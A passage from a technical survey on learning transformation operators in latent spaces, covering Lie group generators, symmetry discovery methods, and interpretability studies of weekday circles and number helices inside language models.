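| Elastic distortion | 80.40% |
| RandAugment, a standard set of image changes | 87.94% |
| Operators with the same scale everywhere | 70.35% |
| Operators with scales from the coefficient encoder | 93.57% |

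Using the operators at the same scale everywhere made the classifier worse than using no variation at all, while adapting the scales to each code gave the best result in the table. To describe a dataset completely, a dictionary of generators must therefore also specify where each generator applies.

The 93.57% result relied on more than ten labels per class, because the coefficient encoder was trained using another classifier that had itself been trained on labelled MNIST digits. The standard methods in the table did not use such a classifier.

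### Letting a network infer the coefficients

In all these models, the slowest part of training was the search for coefficients. Connor, Fallah and Rozell had already sped it up by alternating two steps. The first adjusts the coefficients slightly to reduce the squared error, and the second moves every coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This method makes some coefficients exactly zero and runs well on graphics processors. Finding the coefficients for 100 pairs took 1.67 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for the earlier method.

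Even so, this is too slow for a network that trains for hundreds of thousands of steps. Fallah, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators*, replaced the search with a network that looks at both codes, z and z′, and returns a distribution for each coefficient. A second network sees only z and predicts which movements are likely from there. For coefficients c drawn from the first distribution, training minimises

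‖z′ − exp(Σₘ cₘΨₘ)z‖² + β D(q(c | z, z′) ‖ p(c | z))

where q comes from the first network and p from the second. The second network does the job of the coefficient encoder, but it needs no class labels.

On points from a swiss roll, this method trained about 16 times faster than an exact search. With enough random samples per pair, it matched the search's accuracy. When the researchers also set small coefficients to exactly zero, two operators remained in use, as with the exact search. Without this step, three remained, because small nonzero coefficients kept an unnecessary operator in use.

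Fallah and colleagues then built the operators into contrastive learning, a way to train an image network without labels or a decoder. The network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. In their system, ManifoldCLR, the second network samples a plausible movement, an operator applies it to the features of one version, and the moved features are included in the comparison. All the parts train together from random weights.

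Without a decoder, the useless solution returns, since the network could make each pair easy to fit by giving every photograph nearly the same features. Fallah and colleagues limit this by treating z′ as a fixed target when they compute the gradient of the operator error. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell from 38.68% to 31.97% without this step. They also monitor the ratio

‖z′ − exp(Σₘ cₘΨₘ)z‖² / ‖z′ − z‖²

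which compares the error after the movement with the error of not moving at all. If all the features shrink together, both errors shrink, but the ratio need not improve. It is a useful check for any latent space, because a small error by itself may mean only that the two points were already close.

The features had 512 dimensions, so a dictionary of 128 full operators would need 128 × 512² entries, or 33.6 million. Fallah and colleagues divided the features into eight blocks of 64 and gave each operator a separate 64 × 64 matrix for each block. Each operator's eight matrices share one coefficient. This reduced the dictionary to 128 × 8 × 64² entries, or 4.2 million, with little effect on accuracy.

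Block-diagonal operators make this saving, but they cannot carry anything from one block to another. During training, the network can arrange its features to fit the blocks. A network that is already trained, however, may contain a circle whose plane extends across several blocks, and the operators could not rotate it. The blocks also reduced the variety of the features. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, was 5.87 with full matrices, 5.25 with blocks of 64 and 3.32 with blocks of 16.

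To compare methods, Fallah and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The baseline was SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. It normally compares photographs through a small extra network, the projection head, which researchers discard after training. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Projection head | CIFAR10 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
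|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | 89.04% | 86.68% | 39.74% |
| ManifoldCLR | yes | 90.03% | 87.33% | 42.77% |
| SimCLR | no | 88.58% | 84.53% | 36.26% |
| Straight-line mixing of features | no | 86.52% | 83.02% | 38.33% |
| ManifoldCLR | no | 88.89% | 84.99% | 38.68% |
| ManifoldCLR on the first 64 features | no | 89.73% | 87.47% | 42.22% |

With a projection head, the operators raised accuracy by 0.65 to 3.03 percentage points. Without one, moving along the straight line between two versions of a photograph did nearly as well as the operators on TinyImageNet, so most of the gain there did not depend on curved paths. On the other two datasets, straight-line mixing lowered accuracy and the operators raised it slightly, which is better evidence that the curved paths matter. Training on TinyImageNet took about 24 hours with the operators, compared with 9 for the baselines.

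The benefit was larger when labels were scarce. Fallah and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen features with five labelled images per class and used the operators to vary the unlabelled images. This improved accuracy by an average of 8.61% on CIFAR10, 5.47% on STL-10 and 1.58% on TinyImageNet, compared with training on the labelled images alone. With 100 labels per class, the improvements were all below 1%.

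As in the earlier models, the pairs determined which changes the operators had to model. Here the two versions of a photograph differed by cropping, colour changes and mirroring, which the researchers had specified. The second network still learned to use the operators differently for different subjects, although it was trained without labels. It used one operator most for horses and deer, another for dogs and cats, and another for trucks, cars and airplanes. These patterns show that the likely movements vary with the content of the picture, but they do not show what each operator does.

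Fallah and colleagues also found that the operators' starting values affected their eigenvalues after training. They therefore started every operator as a set of plane rotations with almost no growth, to keep the operators from making the features grow without limit. If the trained operators turn out to be close to rotations, either the data or the starting values could be the reason.

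## Which movements a linear generator can describe

A linear generator can produce only certain curves, so some movements have no generator. Some sets of points are also so easy to fit that a perfect fit is not evidence that the generator describes the underlying movement.

### Circles, spirals and lines

The eigenvalues of A determine the shape of its orbits. Real eigenvalues produce growth or decay. A complex pair a ± ib rotates points in a plane at rate b and scales their distance from the centre by exp(at).

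| Eigenvalues of A | Orbit |
|---|---|
| Real number λ | Exponential growth or decay along a line |
| ±ib | Circle or ellipse |
| a ± ib, with a not zero | Spiral |
| ±ib₁ and ±ib₂ | Curve that winds around a torus |

In many dimensions, an orbit is a sum of such movements.

The table does not include movement along a line at constant speed. To get it, we give every point an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The generator can multiply this 1 by a fixed vector v, so the velocity becomes Ax + v. If A is zero, the point moves in a straight line, as when a researcher adds a steering vector. If A rotates a plane and v points out of that plane, the orbit is a helix. The enlarged matrix has too few eigenvectors, so the eigenvector form of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues can only approximate that matrix.

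The extra coordinate also lets a linear generator describe rotation around any point m. The velocity is J(x − m), which is Jx plus the fixed vector −Jm. In *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a circle centred at (1, 1), which a rotation around the origin moves somewhere else. They avoid the problem by subtracting the mean from each batch of points. This works when the points are spread evenly around the full circle, but not when they cover only an arc, because the mean of an arc is not the centre of its circle.

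### Adding five on a helix

Numbers make a good example because they can use circles and a line together. Consider the curve

h(n) = (cos 2πn/10, sin 2πn/10, cos 2πn/100, sin 2πn/100, n, 1)

The first two coordinates go around once every 10 numbers and the next two once every 100. The fifth moves along a line, and the last is the constant. This curve is idealised, though researchers have fitted similar helices to numbers in language models. For each unit of t, its generator turns the first plane by 36 degrees and the second by 3.6 degrees, and moves the fifth coordinate by 1. To add 5, we apply exp(5A):

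| Part of the curve | At 27 | Change | At 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 252° | +180° | 72° |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | +18° | 115.2° |
| Line | 27 | +5 | 32 |

The same matrix maps 4 to 9 and 61 to 66, with no separate rule for carrying. When 27 becomes 32, the fast circle wraps from 7 to 2, and the slow circle turns far enough to match the new tens digit.

The two circles complement each other. If both have radius 1, neighbouring numbers are 0.62 apart on the fast circle, but 7 and 27 fall on the same point. The slow circle separates 7 from 27 clearly, but neighbours on it are only 0.06 apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish.

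The generator describes "add 5" once we know the amount is 5. To compute 27 + 5, a network also has to get that amount from another vector, and exp(tA) does not describe that step.

### A test that uses only distances

The rotation generator J is antisymmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. For any such matrix, the transpose of exp(sA) is exp(−sA). The inner product of two points on the same orbit is therefore

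x(s)·x(t) = x₀ᵀ exp(−sA) exp(tA) x₀ = x₀ᵀ exp((t − s)A) x₀

which depends only on the separation t − s. On the two circles of the number helix, for example, the inner product of 27 and 32 is cos 180° + cos 18°, or −0.05, and so is that of 61 and 66.

The reverse also holds. Suppose the inner products of equally spaced points x₀, x₁, …, xₙ depend only on the points' separation. We can then define a map that sends each point to the next, and each weighted sum of points to the same weighted sum of their successors. This map preserves length, because the length of a weighted sum depends only on the inner products, which are the same for the successors. A sum that equals zero therefore goes to zero, so the map is well defined. If the space has at least one dimension that the points do not use, we can extend the map to a rotation of the whole space, and every rotation has an antisymmetric generator.

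The line in the number helix adds n × m to the inner product of n and m, so the inner product no longer depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The distance between their points on the helix still does, and the same argument then gives a rotation combined with a fixed displacement. Subtracting a mean also leaves distances unchanged, so they are a better choice than inner products for real activations.

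To apply the test, a researcher averages the activations for each value, computes the distance between each pair of averages, and groups the distances by how many steps apart the two values are in the cycle. The distances within each group should be equal. Seven weekdays give 21 distances in three groups of seven, and twelve months give 66 distances in six groups. The test requires many distances to match, and it does not involve fitting a matrix.

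The distances must also differ between groups. Seven unrelated directions of equal length are all equally far apart, so without this requirement they would pass the test with the days in any order. On a ring of radius 1, the distances are 0.87 for neighbours, 1.56 for days two apart and 1.95 for days three apart.

Some curves fail the test although they have a generator. The points (2 cos θ, sin θ) lie on an ellipse, and [[0, −2], [½, 0]] moves them around it, but equal steps in θ cover unequal distances. The distances become equal if we measure length with a different inner product. Yang, Walters and colleagues (2023) show in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* that the generator A preserves the generalised inner product uᵀMv exactly when AᵀM + MA = 0. For the ellipse, M is diagonal with entries ¼ and 1, and the ellipse is a circle under this inner product.

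### Where a single generator fails

Many curves have ends, but exp(tA) is defined for every t, so an orbit continues past the last data point. For example, the character counts that Gurnee and colleagues averaged run only from 1 to 150. An orbit may slow down as it approaches a fixed point, but it never reaches that point. A generator can still describe the curve between its ends if something else specifies where to stop.

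An orbit also cannot branch or cross itself, because only one path leads on from each point. A figure of eight in the plane is therefore not an orbit, but it can be a projection of one. For example, the figure of eight (sin t, sin 2t) is a projection of a four-dimensional orbit that never crosses itself. Plotting activations in too few dimensions can therefore show crossings that are absent from the full space, making an orbit look like a path that no linear generator could produce.

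A subtler failure occurs when the spacing between values changes with their size. Suppose a model places each number n at the position log n on a line. The step from 1 to 2 is then 0.69, the step from 10 to 11 is 0.095, and the step from 100 to 101 is 0.010. Doubling a number is always a step of 0.69. One generator fits the whole line, but its coefficient is constant only for doubling a number, not for adding one. The transport operator objective would not reveal this problem, because it estimates a new coefficient for every pair and would fit all of them perfectly. To find it, a researcher has to check whether the same change always gets the same coefficient.

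Culpepper and Olshausen could only approximate the Klein bottle piece by piece because of its shape. Two angles describe a position on it, as on a torus, but going once around in the first angle reverses the direction of the second. If we follow the loop where the second angle is zero, the direction that started as "up" in the second angle has become "down" by the time we return to the start. A generator assigns one velocity to each point, and the velocity changes continuously, so its upward part must be zero somewhere on the loop, and no single generator can move every point up.

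Finally, two movements that do not commute can produce a result that has no generator, even if each of them has one. Double the width of a picture, halve its height and then give it half a turn. The combined matrix is

[[−2, 0], [0, −½]]

If this matrix were exp(A) for a real matrix A, then A would commute with it and so would also have to be diagonal. But the exponential of a real diagonal matrix has only positive numbers on its diagonal. So no choice of coefficients in a single exponential can produce this matrix, although a product of two exponentials can. Even a product of exponentials cannot produce a reflection. Santos-Escriche and colleagues note that methods like theirs would need additional discrete transformations to include reflections.

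### When a perfect fit proves nothing

Seven average activations, one for each weekday, usually have thousands of entries each. They will almost always be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Put them in the columns of a matrix X, and put each day's successor in the same column of Y. Then the matrix

B = YX⁺, where X⁺X = I

sends every day exactly to the next. It would work just as well if we shuffled the names of the days, because linearly independent points can go anywhere. There are 720 ways to arrange seven days in a cycle of successors, and each has a perfect matrix.

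If the seven points lie on a regular ring in a plane, a matrix acting in that plane can produce only six of the 720 cycles through all seven points. These six are the rotations by 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7 of a turn. The fit becomes informative when the points lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are points, or when the researcher fits the matrix on some points and tests it on others.

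Even a matrix B that maps every point exactly to the next may have no real generator. In the span of twelve linearly independent points, one for each month, the matrix that advances every month by one has determinant −1, because a cycle of twelve is a product of eleven swaps and each swap reverses the determinant's sign. The determinant of exp(A) is positive for every real A, so no real generator within that space can produce this matrix. A cycle of seven is a product of six swaps, so its matrix has determinant 1, and it has a real generator that rotates three planes.

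The months are difficult for a linear generator because the weighted sum January − February + March − … − December changes sign at every step from one month to the next, and no real exponential on a line can take 1 to −1. A generator can get around this by rotating that sum half a turn through a direction outside the weighted sums of the months. If the months lie on a smooth ring, the alternating sum is also close to zero, so leaving it out causes little error. An algorithm may therefore find a generator for the months, but an exact one can't stay within their weighted sums.

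A generator that matches every whole step may still be wrong between steps. The generators (2π/7)J and (2π/7 + 2π)J both take Monday to Tuesday in one step. After half a day, the first has rotated Monday by 26 degrees and the second by 206 degrees, to the opposite side of the circle. Activations for times between days, such as Olah's "midnight on Tuesday", could distinguish the two.

Generators are easier to recover when the data contain the transformations themselves. Hu (2025), in *Learning Lie Group Generators from Trajectories*, trained small networks on simulated movements and recovered the generators of combined shifts and rotations with errors below 0.03. The networks received the full transformation at every step, whereas activations show only where a few points went.

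Those few points determine very little of the matrix. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the successors of seven points give 28,672 equations, less than 0.2% of the number of entries in a generator. A penalty on the size of the matrix sets the rest close to zero, so those near-zero values are not evidence about the network.

An autoencoder also leaves the choice of latent axes open. If we change the axes and adjust A and the decoder to match, every prediction stays the same. The eigenvalues of A also stay the same, but angles and lengths in the latent space may change. A trained language model's activations have fixed coordinates, so this choice arises only if the researcher learns new coordinates for them.

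Labels remove some of the ambiguity. Santos-Escriche and colleagues train a predictor together with generators that vary its inputs, so the correct outputs show which movements are allowed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal solution contains only true symmetries. But it may not contain all of them, because any smaller group inside the true one also gives zero error. To recover them all, the learned group must have as many dimensions as the true one.

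### Bending the space first

Like Connor and Rozell with their manifold autoencoder, Yang and colleagues look for latent coordinates in which a movement is linear. They call their method LaLiGAN and write the movement as

x → ψ(exp(tA) φ(x))

where φ is the encoder and ψ the decoder. They prove that this form can approximate a nonlinear group of movements under some conditions. The group must be compact, like the rotations, and no movement except the trivial one may leave any point fixed. The set of orbits must also have no holes in a certain sense.

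In one test, LaLiGAN compressed a simulated chemical reaction with 10,000 measurements into two coordinates. The learned generator was [[0.06, −3.07], [3.05, −0.04]], which is very close to the generator of a rotation. Another test measured how far the learned movements are from commuting with the passage of time. Compared with a linear method in the original coordinates, LaLiGAN reduced this error from 0.084 to 0.030 for a model of predators and prey, but only from 0.0063 to 0.0040 for a pendulum.

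The networks can also produce a false symmetry. Yang and colleagues describe a failure in which all the codes collapsed onto a line. The generator [[2, −2], [−1, 1]] sends every point on that line to zero, so it doesn't move the codes, and the method accepts it as a symmetry. To prevent this, they force the coordinates of the code to differ.

A learned map can correct uneven spacing on a single curve, for example by turning log n back into n. But a flexible network can map any closed curve that does not cross itself onto a circle, with any spacing, so finding a rotation in the new coordinates is weak evidence unless the map also works for values held out of training.

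No map can change how long an orbit takes. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, but a linear rotation of the plane gives all orbits the same period. The linear equation that LaLiGAN produces for the pendulum can therefore only be an approximation.

### Searching without pairs

LaLiGAN learns its generators with an earlier method, LieGAN, which does not need data showing which point should move to which. LieGAN draws random coefficients, uses them to weight the generators, and moves the data by the exponential of the result. It trains a discriminator network to distinguish the moved data from the original, and trains the generators to make the discriminator fail. On simulated data of two bodies circling each other, the learned generator had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the true rotation, compared with 0.4880 for an adapted version of an older method, Augerino.

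For rotations, the discriminator can fail completely only if the data are spread evenly along each orbit. If a text mentions Friday far more often than Tuesday, rotating the ring of days by one day changes how often each position occurs, so the discriminator can detect the rotation even if the ring is perfect. Yang and colleagues prove that a partly correct symmetry still does better than a wrong one, but only under further assumptions.

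One LieGAN experiment used a function that stays the same after every seventh of a turn, similar to the cycle of weekdays, and allowed only whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. LieGAN found the generator for a seventh of a turn with an average error of 0.003. However, generators for two or three sevenths would satisfy the objective equally well, because the 21 allowed coefficients would still reach each of the seven positions three times. The method can find the group of seven rotations, but identifying which rotation means "next day" requires labelled pairs.

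LieGAN has more trouble when several planes turn at linked rates, as they do in the number helix. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) reports that LieGAN's generators were 65 to 72 degrees away from the true ones in such tests, where 90 degrees means no overlap. More data did not fix this. The paper's own method came within 2.5 degrees. LieGAN also needs a separate training run for every function, sample size and random start.

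Linear algebra can sometimes replace this search. If A moves points along a surface, then the velocity Ax at each point x on the surface has no component perpendicular to it, which is a linear condition on the entries of A. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) extends linear-algebraic methods of this kind to nonlinear movements. LieNLSD, a 2025 method that *LieDiscover* (2026) uses as a baseline, builds the velocities from a fixed library of functions and finds the number of generators and a formula for each. It can find only movements that its library can express.

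### Operators for whole steps

Most of the examples so far give a movement its own plane. For pictures, this can force the encoder to be discontinuous, so that an almost invisible change in the picture causes a large change in the code. Facebook AI's *Building AI that can understand variation in the world around us* (2021) illustrates this with an equilateral triangle. Turning the triangle by 120 degrees leaves the picture unchanged, so the coordinates reserved for orientation must stay the same too. If we add a tiny dot to one corner, the original and turned pictures differ, and their orientation codes must be far apart.

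The proposed solution is a "distributed" operator that may act on the whole latent space. It consists of blocks, and each step shifts the coordinates within a block by one place, with the last moving to the first. The 2021 version required researchers to specify the transformations in advance.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, also learned such an operator. They rotated handwritten digits in steps of 36 degrees, trained on rotations of up to 72 degrees in either direction, and tested on rotations around the full circle. Outside the training range, accuracy fell sharply without an operator but declined only slightly with either a fixed or a learned one. Operators trained separately on horizontal and vertical shifts also worked on most combinations of the two.

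The paper penalises the difference between φ⁷⁰ and the identity to keep the learned operator φ periodic. It notes that the exponent did not have to match the true period. But 70 is a multiple of 10, the number of steps in a full turn, so the penalty is zero for the true rotation. The experiment does not show what would happen with an exponent that is not a multiple of 10, such as 64.

The fixed operator for rotations has seven blocks of ten coordinates. Each block is a cycle of even length, so its determinant is −1, and the determinant of the whole operator, the product of these seven, is also −1. Like the cycle of months, the operator therefore has no real generator. It can be applied in whole steps, but no continuous path of real matrices exp(tA) connects them.

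Dinh and Deny gave the algorithm each picture's rotation angle during training but not during testing. They acknowledge that nobody has shown these methods to work outside the training range on large, complex datasets, and that no theory predicts how far an operator will extrapolate.

### Velocities from a neural network

We can also keep the continuous movement and give up linearity. Song, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis*, replace Ax with velocities that neural networks compute:

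zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Σₖ gₖ(∇uₖ(z, t) + rₖ(z))

The coefficients gₖ determine which few movements are active and how fast they are. The term ∇uₖ is the gradient of a learned scalar function, and rₖ is a circulating flow that neither spreads points out nor draws them together. A linear generator splits the same way. Its symmetric part, ½(A + Aᵀ), gives the gradient of a quadratic function, and its antisymmetric part, ½(A − Aᵀ), produces only rotation.

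Such a flow can slow down near the end of a curve or speed up where the spacing is wider. However, its steps no longer combine exactly, because each one follows the velocity at its starting point, as in the first-order approximation. One step at double speed does not in general equal two ordinary steps, and a step backwards does not exactly undo a step forwards.

Training is also more complicated. Extra penalties keep rₖ from spreading points out and encourage ∇uₖ to take efficient paths. Song and colleagues first train the model to choose the movements and only then let it learn their speeds, because otherwise it could use the speeds to make the choice. They measured how far the decoded pictures were from the true ones along sequences of transformed digits:

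| Model | Labels for transformations | Scaling | Rotation | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | no | 1275 | 1311 | 1369 |
| FactorVAE | no | 660 | 632 | 662 |
| Sparse Transformation Analysis | no | 281 | 231 | 293 |
| LatentFlow, its predecessor | yes | 185 | 154 | 159 |

The new model was far better than the other models trained without labels, but worse than its predecessor, LatentFlow, which was trained with labels. On scaling and rotation together, the new model was better than LatentFlow, with an error of 293 compared with 494.

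These results somewhat overstate the model's performance. The training sequences were generated from the same assumptions about sparse changes that the model makes. The researchers also computed the errors after looking at the learned flows and picking the one that most resembled each transformation. Neither point explains the whole gap between this model and the others trained without labels, but other video may not fit the assumptions about sparse changes as well.

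Later models reuse the idea. *DGFamba* (2025) uses such flows to recognise images across different visual styles. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) trains a latent flow with a separate input for each factor, such as shape or colour. Its basic training objective constrains only the total velocity, so several factors can account for the same change. Miao and Rao had the same difficulty with linear generators, when different sets of matrices gave the same sum.

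## Dates and numbers as circles and helices in language models

The earlier sections idealised the ring of weekdays and the number helix, but researchers have found similar curves inside language models. A study of such a curve can show that activations have a certain shape, that later layers use a point's position on the curve, or that some layer moves points along it by a fixed rule. Only the third finding would show a transport operator in the model, and the evidence for operators is much weaker than the evidence for shapes.

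### Circles found by grouping SAE features

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes a search for features that need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues reasoned that a sparse autoencoder would cover a circle with many dictionary elements pointing in similar directions. They grouped the elements by the angles between them, rebuilt each activation from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components. GPT-2 small had circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

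The plots show the two components in which the circle is clearest, usually the second and third. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, which also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A rotation could still move each point around its own ring on the cone. The choice of plane is a bigger worry, because some planes will show a ring by chance if enough are examined. As a check, the researchers automatically scored all 1,000 groups from GPT-2. A group scored well if no change of axes could split its points into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, so these circles are unusual. But the search found few other interpretable shapes, and the researchers do not know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

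*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how SAE features divide up a curved shape. In SAEs trained on artificial doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips, a feature's role depended on how many features the SAE could use for each point. A feature covered a single spot, served as one of a few coordinates for the whole shape, or covered a region that overlapped with those of other features. In real models, Goodfire found overlapping regions. On a temperature curve, for example, one feature is active at the cold end and another at the hot end.

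Shared coordinates would have suited a transport operator best, because a generator could act on them directly. As an earlier section showed, a generator cannot act on the coefficients of features that switch off along part of the curve. But we can still fit one in the space spanned by the whole group's directions, because that space contains the curve. Goodfire groups features by statistical links in when they are active, and shows several shapes found this way in Llama 3.1 8B. These are selected examples, and Goodfire does not report how often the method fails.

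### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use their circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so having the circles is not enough to do this arithmetic.

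For the other two models, the researchers changed the activation at the weekday's token. They fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about Thursday. The position on the circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that later layers use. In Mistral, the researchers also tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the normal radius, and the results suggest that the angle encodes the day.

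The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as the fitted plane at layer 8 of Mistral. It shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (lower means a stronger effect). At layer 6, the same fitted plane had almost no effect (0.03), but the same SAE plane still reached −2.32. This is good evidence that the circle is not just the result of choosing a projection that looks round.

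These experiments show that the models use the circle, but they do not identify an operator that moves a point along it. The researchers placed the point at its new position themselves, whereas the model has to get from Monday to Wednesday on its own to answer "two days from Monday". Sheridan Feucht and others later found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle and still do the calculation some other way.

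### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the ring is continuous between the days, using the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday. Olah's test with "midnight on Tuesday" would require this of a continuous ring.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation due to the hour, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the weekdays. When they moved a day halfway to its neighbour along the ring, the hour the model predicted for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. A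 move of the same size in the direction that separates late from early changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the points moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days. This suggests that a point between Monday and Tuesday does not represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

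The researchers found further support by measuring how much a small change in layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them. But the scores for the weekday words account for much of this pattern, and they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where a model's normal activations lie.

The weekdays therefore support a transport operator in the form of a matrix for whole-day steps, and little more. Given the measured spacing, a rotation by one seventh of a turn is off by at most about 8 degrees for any single day. But without meaningful points between the days, one cannot tell which generator produces that step. Weekdays are also an unusually hard test of continuity because there are only seven of them. Dates of the year fill the gaps between months much more densely, and other researchers have found that all 365 form a loop in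 word and text embeddings, the vectors that simpler models assign to words and passages.

### A centre that moves with the context

Researchers usually draw these curves through averages, one for each day or number, and averaging removes the effect of the surrounding text. Gupta and colleagues therefore also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. Individual activations for the same day were widely scattered. They typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from that day's average, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 times the radius apart.

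The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. The seven versions of each excerpt formed a ring with roughly the same arrangement and orientation, but its centre varied between excerpts. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The ring therefore exists in individual contexts as well as on average.

This matters for a rotation, which needs a centre. The two scatter figures imply that the centre typically moves by about 0.6 radii. If we rotate by one day around the average centre instead of the true one, the error is 0.87 times this distance, or about half a radius, which is more than half the distance to the next day. Adding the difference between the average Tuesday and the average Monday avoids this problem, because the shift affects both days equally. A rotation learned from averages needs a way to estimate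 the centre from the context, which a single activation does not directly provide.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems right. In GPT-J's early activations, one component grows roughly in line with the number, and others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The researchers added a period of 100 and fitted the curve

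helix(a) = C · (a, cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T, …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where the matrix C places these nine functions in the model's activation space. This is the number helix of the earlier section with two more circles.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's activation with the fitted point for the right one. The table gives the largest resulting rise, over all layers, in the model's score for the right answer. For comparison, the researchers also inserted the true activation, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial fit with nine terms:

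| Task | True activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the true activation and does better than the principal components, which follow the data without assuming a formula. Without its straight line, the helix still scores 6.83 on addition, so most of the useful information is in the circles. On the other three tasks, it does worse than the principal components, and on division it does no better than a polynomial. The helix therefore seems to miss some of the structure in how the model represents numbers.

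This fit uses only nine functions for 100 numbers, so it could have failed, unlike a matrix fitted to seven weekdays. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting curve had no effect on the answers. Holding some numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference. These results are strong evidence for the shape and that the model uses it in addition.

On the circle of period 2, the sine of every whole number is zero and the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so the circle reduces to a sign that distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. Adding 1 flips this sign. As with the cycle of twelve months, no continuous operator with a real generator can do that without moving points out of the space that the numbers occupy. Such an operator can add 2, because that leaves the sign unchanged.

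### The Clock procedure

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning one helix by the amount of the other, like the hand of a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described such a procedure in small transformers trained on modular addition.

In the proposed mechanism, GPT-J places a and b on helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, which carry information between tokens, copy both to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. There the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process one token's vector at a time, build the helix point for a + b in layers 14 to 18. In layers 19 to 27, the MLPs turn this point into the answer.

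Several measurements support this division of labour. Only 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' total effect. Most of the important neurons in the earlier MLPs respond to a and b separately, while most of those in the later MLPs respond to a + b. At some layers, helix(a + b), which uses nine functions, describes the last token better than 27 principal components do.

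The step in which two helix points become one is still unexplained, and it is the step that an operator would describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

where α and β are the angles of a and b on one of the circles. This is what happens when exp(bA) acts on the point for a, but the network would have to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and the researchers could not find this computation in the model.

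A model that stores numbers on a helix will represent the answer on the helix whether it adds by rotation, a table of memorised sums or a collection of rules of thumb, so finding helix(a + b) at the last token does not show which method it used. Other researchers have argued for rules of thumb in the same three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, helix(a + b) affects the answer less than in the other two, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. Models that split numbers into separate digits must also combine them somehow.

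### Why text produces circles

These shapes may come from the text itself. Some simple models learn a vector for each word only from how often words occur near each other. In such a model, the inner product of two word vectors is approximately

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found in Wikipedia that this quantity depends mainly on how far apart two months are. April and June have about the same value as October and December.

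By the argument about inner products in the previous section, there must then be a rotation that takes every month to the next. Word counts alone can thus produce points that have an exact operator. Karkada and colleagues also derive the curve. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vectors follow, up to an overall scale,

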